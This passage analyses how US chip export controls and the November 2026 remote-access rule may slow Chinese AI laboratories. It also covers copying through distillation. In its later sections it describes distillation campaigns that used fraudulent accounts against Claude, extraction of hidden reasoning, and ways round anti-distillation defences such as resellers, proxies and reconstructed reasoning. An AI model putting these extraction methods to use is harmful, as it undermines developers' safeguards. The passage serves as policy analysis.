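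The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work "as a unified whole". On that wording, a laboratory might be able to rent small clusters at several unconnected sites without triggering the rule. It could run separate small experiments at each site, but it couldn't combine the sites for one large training run.

The rule also covers chips that data centres already have. An operator that starts providing large amounts of compute to Chinese customers needs a licence even if it received the chips for another purpose (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are, and BIS will presume a violation if the data centre won't provide enough information.

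BIS now also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

### What could weaken it

Much depends on how BIS uses its discretion. It will decide applications case by case, but The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't specify which factors BIS will consider for data centres or what happens to an operator that applies for a licence and fails to get one.

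No licence is needed for compute that only runs a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests content or products. This exemption could matter a lot. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, notes that the operator of the two largest data centres in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Chips used to recommend videos can also train language models, so BIS would have to verify how they are being used. The analyst Chris McGuire warned that a broad reading of the exemption could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

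Chinese companies may also find other places to rent computing capacity. The rule doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Middlemen have already caused leaks, and American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

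The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought the law had to change first, but Congress hasn't passed the bill. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. There are also political doubts about enforcement. BIS's announcement says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it, and ChinaTalk is unsure whether the department will act.

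American pressure was already limiting Chinese companies' access to chips. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle called off a deal with Tencent in early November after US officials raised concerns. The deal would reportedly have given Tencent the use of 100,000 chips for five years. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for a total of 1.12 million H200s for data centres in South-east Asia, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

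### How long the delay could be

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's compute. They provide about a third of the compute that could train the most advanced models, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

These shares are uncertain. In April, before it rebuilt its model, ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of China's total compute. The Institute for Progress, a think-tank in Washington, estimates that rented chips make up nearly a quarter of the supply and smuggled chips another fifth.

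ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how long it delays China's access to frontier compute. If China reaches in June the frontier compute it would otherwise have had in March, the delay is three months. In its model, each additional ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. The largest unknown is how much rented compute the rule will stop, which accounts for about half the spread in the results.

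The next table uses 1.1 months for "a little over a month". Its estimates of the immediate effect on algorithmic progress come from the research equation, with equal weights on compute and labour, σ = 1 and no penalty for working in parallel. They assume that research compute shrinks in proportion to frontier compute.

| Rented compute stopped | Delay in frontier compute by end of 2028 | Frontier compute left after the cut | Speed of research with human researchers |
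|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 months | 92% | 96% |
| 50% | 5–6 months | 83% | 91% |
| 100% | 11 months | 67% | 82% |

If AI systems did all the research, it would slow in proportion to compute, to 67 per cent of its former speed in the last row. In all these cases the cut is much smaller than the fivefold or tenfold differences cited in arguments about denial, because the rule removes only one of China's sources of chips. If the Institute for Progress is right and China lost all its smuggled and rented chips, total compute would fall by a factor of about 1.8, and human researchers would work at about three-quarters of their former speed.

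If China's frontier compute grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's chip stock, it would make up a loss of one-third in about four months. ChinaTalk's figure of 11 months, in the last row, fits a growth rate closer to 1.6-fold a year, or a future in which rented chips would have become a larger share of the total by 2028. The delay therefore depends heavily on how quickly China can add chips from other sources.

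ChinaTalk expects Chinese laboratories to lag less in capability than in compute, because followers can learn from the leaders, distil their models or steal them. ChinaTalk's model also counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. These matter for large training runs and full-scale trials, but many experiments need far fewer chips.

### What the companies report

Tencent has changed its account of its chip supply. In November 2023, its president, Martin Lau, said it had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan models, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*. In August 2025 it still claimed to have enough for several years of training, according to ServerNews' *Tencent*. But on 18 November 2026, two days after BIS released the new rule, Lau said the rule would probably slow development of Tencent's next model in the near term (Reuters,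 in The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*).

The expected slowdown is hard to blame on a lack of money, since Tencent invested 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. But Lau had an incentive to emphasise the American rule, because he could cite it to investors as an outside reason for any delay to the next model.

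Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on a quarterly earnings call that 2027 and 2028 might be the tightest years for compute in China, according to the Hong Kong outlet HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力*. He also said Alibaba might lower its target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. A shortage of cash may be part of the reason, since the company's investments left it with a negative free cash flow of 34 billion yuan that quarter.

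Alibaba's response is to train its Qwen models mainly on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head. Wu said Alibaba had already begun training the next generation on them. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports that T-Head had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing earlier that month, so his confidence deserves some caution. DeepSeek is also reportedly training its next flagship models on Chinese chips, made by Huawei.

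Z.ai's conduct is harder to interpret. The company released GLM-5.3 the day after BIS published the new rule, so the rule came too late to affect that model. Z.ai kept the same base model as before and credited the improvement mainly to post-training, according to *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A laboratory might do this because it couldn't get a large cluster for a new pretraining run, or because it found post-training a better investment, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5.

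Smaller laboratories, including Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, are more exposed to chip controls than Tencent and Alibaba. Hindustan Times reports that the smaller laboratories make no profit and have to keep releasing models to raise money. Tencent and Alibaba are believed to have big stockpiles of Nvidia chips and get priority for the best Chinese ones.

### Customers, final runs and experiments

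A country can protect its research by taking chips from customers only if those chips are suitable for research, and in China they often aren't. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the company's cloud business mainly runs inference, for which a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips is now enough. Training still depends much more on Nvidia. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories show signs of the use of Blackwell chips, a recent Nvidia generation that Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle.

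A chip shortage can slow research at a company that still serves its users well. In 2023, Lau said Tencent would try to move inference to weaker chips and keep the best ones for training. Tencent has already done much of that, so it has less to gain from moving more chips from serving customers to training. The shortage will slow research less if Chinese chips become good enough for training.

Tencent has also changed how it allocates compute. In 2025 it said that chip shortages were holding back its cloud business because it was reserving AI chips for its own use. The launch of its Hy3 model then attracted so many users that its systems temporarily overloaded, and it rapidly added capacity (Caixin Global, *Tech Brief July 13* (2026)). By the third quarter of 2026 it was giving more compute to cloud customers (The Business Times, *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from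 AI demand*). These reports suggest that demand from users can compete with research for compute, but they don't show how much compute research lost, because Tencent's "own use" includes products as well as research.

Alibaba also expects the shortage to affect its customers. Wu said the new rule would affect next year's products and services, and forecast that cloud revenue would grow by 30 to 45 per cent in the next fiscal year, compared with 53 per cent in the latest quarter. Companies that only build applications seem less exposed. Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, told AFP that the effect on them had been minimal, because few train their own models.

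It is less clear how the loss will divide between final training runs and experiments. Lau said that the next model would take longer, which could mean a slower final run, fewer experiments or both. But final runs took only about 12 per cent of R&D compute at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax. If a laboratory with a similar split lost a third of its R&D compute, cancelling its final runs would not make up the whole loss. It would also have to cut experiments or other development work, unless it reassigned suitable chips from serving customers.

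Chip controls should affect trials on a few hundred chips least, since a laboratory can run them on its stockpile or on rented clusters below the limit. Larger trials need the same clusters as the final run. A final run that takes three months on a full cluster takes four and a half on two-thirds of it, and nobody else can use those chips until it finishes. A small company that needs a new model to raise money will probably give the final run priority. It may then release its next model nearly on time but learn less about how to build the one after.

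### Whether scarcity helps

Some people argue that the controls backfire by forcing Chinese laboratories to become more efficient. The usual example is DeepSeek, which trained powerful models with a fraction of its American rivals' compute. Other Chinese developers also release mixture-of-experts models. Tencent's Hy4 flash uses 12 billion of its 224 billion parameters at a time, and Baidu's Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview uses 14 billion of its 280 billion. Lau says Tencent trained Hy4 very efficiently.

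A chip shortage is a good reason to build such models, but so is saving money. Any company with many customers spends less if its models are cheaper to run, and Chinese developers are competing hard on price. Tencent charges only 0.5 yuan per million input tokens for Hy4 flash. The efficiency of Chinese models therefore isn't enough to determine how much of it the controls caused.

To make up for losing a third of its training compute, a laboratory must make its algorithms 1.5 times as efficient. If it publishes the new methods, it gains on American competitors only until they adopt them too.

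A plateau could make methods developed for small training runs more valuable. These methods risk becoming obsolete while American runs keep growing. If the largest runs stopped growing, they would stay useful for longer, and a laboratory with fewer chips would have more time to find and refine them.

### Domestic chips

The controls also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips, which could eventually make the controls irrelevant. Lau expects the new rule to speed up the development of domestic supply, and Zhang Yi of the research firm iiMedia told AFP that the shift could become irreversible. Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. UBS expects domestic manufacturers to supply nearly 90 per cent of the market in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025.

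A larger market share for Chinese chipmakers doesn't necessarily mean that China has more chips. Suppose China buys 40 domestic chips and 60 foreign ones. If foreign purchases fall to 4 and domestic purchases stay at 40, the domestic share rises to about 91 per cent, even though Chinese factories have produced no more chips and total supply has fallen by more than half.

Chinese chips remain difficult to produce. CXMT, a Chinese memory manufacturer, has begun making HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, has limited capacity and can't make the most advanced chips. These problems come largely from the difficulty of getting high-end chipmaking tools, which American policy also restricts. The controls therefore increase demand for Chinese chips while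 making them harder to produce.

The November rule also affects Chinese-designed chips, because foreign factories make some of them. It removes ways for these factories to supply advanced chips to Chinese designers without a licence. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause some shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites.

Wu expects Alibaba to greatly expand its domestic chip supply after 2028. If he is right, the controls will hold Chinese laboratories back most in the next two years. A research advantage in that period could still matter a lot if automation speeds up AI research before it ends.

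### Why the record can't settle the question

The effect of the controls on Chinese laboratories is the difference between how they have done since 2022 and how they would have done without the controls. Improvement since 2022 alone therefore doesn't show that the controls failed. Suppose a laboratory was twelve months behind the leaders before the controls and is nine months behind now. If it would have been only six months behind without the controls, they set it back by three months even though the gap narrowed.

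Stockpiles also make the timing of a slowdown misleading. A company with enough chips for several years may be unaffected when a rule takes effect and then slow down much later, when many other things have changed. Observers might also overestimate the effect of US controls by blaming them for the entire chip shortage, when China's own block on H200 imports adds to it.

The effect of the November rule will be no easier to isolate. Within weeks of the rule's release, Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips, and American laboratories were already making their models harder to distil. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, any of these measures could be responsible.

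A better test would be whether Chinese laboratories that relied most on rented chips take longer to release new models after February 2027 than those with large stockpiles. But the second group includes Alibaba and Tencent, which also have far more money. Engineers also tend to move to laboratories with more compute. If they left a stalled start-up for Alibaba, the difference between the groups would grow even though China had not lost their work.

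## How much of a research lead is copied

Ideas cross borders more easily than chips do. If Chinese laboratories can adopt American discoveries soon after American companies make them, a shortage of chips for their own research may not hold them back much. This objection applies equally to the argument from experiments and the argument from automated research, because the amount of compute behind a discovery doesn't matter to a rival that can copy it.

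### What each way of copying takes

Reading a paper or downloading an open model (one whose parameters the developer has released) lets a laboratory skip the failed attempts behind a discovery, but it still has to train its own model with the new method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes that this takes three months, during which the leaders advance further. American companies can copy published Chinese methods in the same way. The leaders now publish less. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

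Pilz and colleagues think that efficiency gains now spread mainly through employees who change companies. A new hire can save colleagues experiments by telling them which ideas failed as well as which worked. But researchers often move to where there are more chips. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay.

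Sometimes a competitor can reproduce much of an advance after learning little more than that it works. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, in seven months, knowing only the broad outline of the design. They trained it for four weeks on 64 chips of a type released in 2017. It scored 80 on an accuracy test, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90. Several laboratories also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Imitators still have to run experiments, but they explore fewer dead ends.

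A laboratory can also save money by waiting. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, leading companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and reinforcement-learning tasks, and suppliers often sell these to more buyers months later at much lower prices. A later buyer still needs chips to train on them, but not to find out which kinds of data are worth making.

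A country that steals a finished model can skip the experiments and training, and needs chips only to run it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China steals both algorithmic secrets and models but stays three to six months behind through 2028 for lack of compute (AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*). This lag is a forecaster's assumption, but it seems reasonable if the stolen model can do AI research, because the country with more chips would start to pull ahead again even if both had the same model.

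None of this has made experiments unnecessary so far, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on them than on final training runs.

### Distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of these exchanges, according to ChinaTalk, and focused on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. By September, Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months (Hindustan Times, *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*).

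Distillation saves compute because the distilled model starts from solutions another company has already found, avoiding much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning. Hindustan Times reports that American companies now use more than half of their compute for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. As more capability comes from that stage, rivals can copy more of it with little compute.

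DeepSeek tested distillation by training small Qwen models on 800,000 answers from its own model R1, about 4 billion tokens. The table gives the percentage of questions each model then answered correctly in MATH, a set of maths problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3 | 71.5 |
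| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Small models retain skill at maths much better than skill at science. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed for broadly similar capability several-fold, and by much more for narrow skills. It doubts that this is enough to overcome a tenfold compute shortage.

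The last step takes few chips. Training a 32-billion-parameter model once on 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. Eight H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed would finish in four to five days. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Training the same model on all of them would take a little over a day on 760 H100s, about the largest cluster a Chinese company can rent without triggering the November 2026 rule.

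However, IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites Anthropic's view that distillation at scale needs substantial compute, so export controls limit it too. This is probably truer of the other training a model needs than of distillation itself. The student must already be a good pretrained model, and Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that a model needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of tasks.

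Observers disagree about how much Chinese AI progress depends on distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). Beren argues that it gives a model a very good start in reasoning but is far from the main driver of progress (*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, 2026). Lambert calls the effect of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February "very mixed" (Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*).

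Some of the evidence of copying is also weaker than it looks. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* reports that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as its creator. But the web is full of text from American chatbots, so a model could learn to give such answers without anyone distilling it on purpose.

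### The countermeasures of late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are collecting training data. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾 研究* (2026). Anthropic estimates that its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent.

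Both results come from the companies themselves, but complaints from China support them. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company told the news site 36Kr that getting useful data may now take ten attempts instead of one, and someone in the AI data business thought the effect on Chinese models might be larger than that of the chip restrictions.

ChinaTalk is less sure that the measures will last. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary, and student models trained on those reconstructions improved greatly. In agentic coding, the customer has to see what the model does to the files, so a Chinese laboratory can copy those actions, test which programs work, and continue with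 its own reinforcement learning.

So the countermeasures may do less to stop copying than to change what a copier needs. A laboratory that has to make up for hidden reasoning with its own reinforcement learning needs more chips, so denying it chips slows it down more.

### How far behind Chinese models are

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months between 2023 and late 2025, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months (Epoch AI). Epoch AI also compared open and closed models from January to May 2026 and found that the open ones trailed by an average of 4 months. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so that figure is also a rough guide to China's lag.

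The four-month figure depends on a generous test. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. It re-estimated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If the open model must instead have the higher central estimate, the lag rises to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

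Other estimates fall in a similar range. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in the autumn Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and says the gap could grow to nine months.

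Bloomberg Intelligence saw much faster convergence, estimating in October that the best Chinese models scored about 3 per cent below American ones, down from about 15 per cent earlier in the year (Inc. Russia). But a percentage gap on a test shrinks as all the models approach full marks, so it can't be converted into a lead in months.

A lag in months can also mislead. It normally measures how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. If the leaders speed up, the same gap in points becomes a shorter lag in months. In early 2026, open models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's index. That gap equals six months if the frontier rises 16 points a year and three months if it rises 32.

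The true gap may be larger than these figures. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to then-current American models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it privately and put it about eight months behind, though it nearly matched the leaders in maths (The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*). The Decoder adds that the centre probably has a political agenda.

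American companies also use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to its estimate of the gap for this, bringing it to about nine months.

### Testing the delay formula

The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. With human researchers and equal weights on compute and labour, a 16-fold shortage divides research effort by 4. The formula that turns lost research effort into lost time then gives

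delay = ln(4)/1.06 ≈ 1.3 years

or 16 months. That covers only algorithms. Allowing for smaller training runs as well, in the way described earlier for a fivefold cut, raises the expected lag to about 22 months. Yet Chinese models are only six to nine months behind.

Copying could explain the difference. The Institute for Progress used the past relationship between compute and capability to calculate an expected lead of 13 months, and estimated from experiments such as DeepSeek's that distillation removes about 6.5 of those months. By its figures, each halving of compute puts a developer 3.25 months further behind, so distillation has the same effect as doubling compute twice. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, therefore likens it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. ChinaTalk calls the evidence behind the estimate useful but scarce.

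Part of the difference may come from using the wrong ratio. 80,000 Hours describes the 16-fold advantage as between countries, while ChinaTalk describes it as between laboratories. An October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, cited by Just Security, gave the United States 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 per cent, a ratio of 5.3. At that ratio, the expected lag is about 9 months for algorithms and 13 months with smaller training runs.

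The ratio between the best laboratory on each side could be smaller still, because several American companies split their country's chips and keep their results from each other. But the ratio is large for some pairs of companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Experiment compute may also matter less than the formula assumes. Without any copying, compute's weight in research would have to be about 0.2 instead of 0.5 for a 16-fold shortage to delay algorithms by only seven months. That seems too low given that companies spend billions of dollars on experiments, and it doesn't explain the effect of smaller training runs. The American advantage may also have grown recently, in which case much of the delay has yet to appear.

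These uncertainties leave a wide range for the effect of copying. If the true ratio is 5.3 and the true gap is nine months, copying must have shortened the expected 13-month gap by about 4 months. If the ratio is 16 and the gap is 6.5 months, copying must have shortened the expected 22-month gap by about 15. In either case, China is still behind after any copying.

### Falling costs help leaders too

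Copying is one reason why a capability that only one company can afford soon becomes available to others. Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of this fall in cost. They write

performance = f(investment)

where f improves over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. The access effect is that a given performance costs less each year. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment buys a better model each year. A follower therefore reaches the old frontier, but the leader uses the same improvements to move on, and keeps its advantage as long as better performance is still possible and worth having.

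A ceiling on performance removes that advantage. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with more compute can hardly do better at this task. A pretraining plateau would remove the advantage only if research could no longer raise the ceiling.

Estimates of how quickly catching up gets easier vary widely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) estimates that the cost of developing an equivalent model falls by a factor of 3 each year, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the training compute needed could fall by a factor of ten or more. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests the yearly factor might be as high as 60. The table shows how long a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's training compute would need to match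 a given model if it could use every improvement immediately.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Follower's compute stays fixed | Follower's compute grows 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 30 months | 15 months |
| 10 times | 14 months | 10 months |
| 60 times | 8 months | 6 months |

Only the highest rate comes close to the gap on public benchmarks. But a commenter on the LessWrong post objected that this rate comes largely from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models can easily look far more efficient. Without these two models, the commenter expected an estimate close to earlier ones. The 60-fold figure may still describe what it takes to catch up with a leader that wastes compute, but it doesn't measure how fast the best algorithms improve.

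### When secrecy makes chips more valuable

A follower can make a discovery itself or wait and copy it, so its lag is roughly the shorter of the two delays. In the earlier example, a follower whose own research would have left it 16 months behind could stay within about 6 months by copying. If secrecy lengthens the copying time to 20 months, the follower is better off relying on its own research, and its lag rises to 16 months. Every further cut in its chips then lengthens the lag, so chip denial and secrecy reinforce each other.

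A pretraining plateau could make copying more rewarding, because laboratories with fewer chips would eventually reach the leaders' scale and get the full benefit of a copied method. Denying them chips would then be less valuable, unless companies got better at keeping their methods secret.

Automated research might help AI companies keep their discoveries from being copied. If AI systems inside a company make most of its discoveries, fewer people may need to understand its methods, and the company can use its best models for research without selling access to them. Rivals would then have fewer people to hire and could not distil those models. But a single theft could be more valuable, because the company's computers would hold both the models and the records of their research.

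Delaying releases has a similar effect. ChinaTalk estimates that if American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese laboratories would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, so the balance between the two might not change much. Laboratories that depend on imitation are especially exposed to such delays. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thinks distillation can help a company catch up but can hardly put it ahead.

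But secrecy reduces the revenue that companies need to buy chips. Anthropic's measures against distillation might cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times, and withholding its best models altogether would cost far more. A company that funds its research by selling access to its newest model has to keep showing rivals what that model can do.
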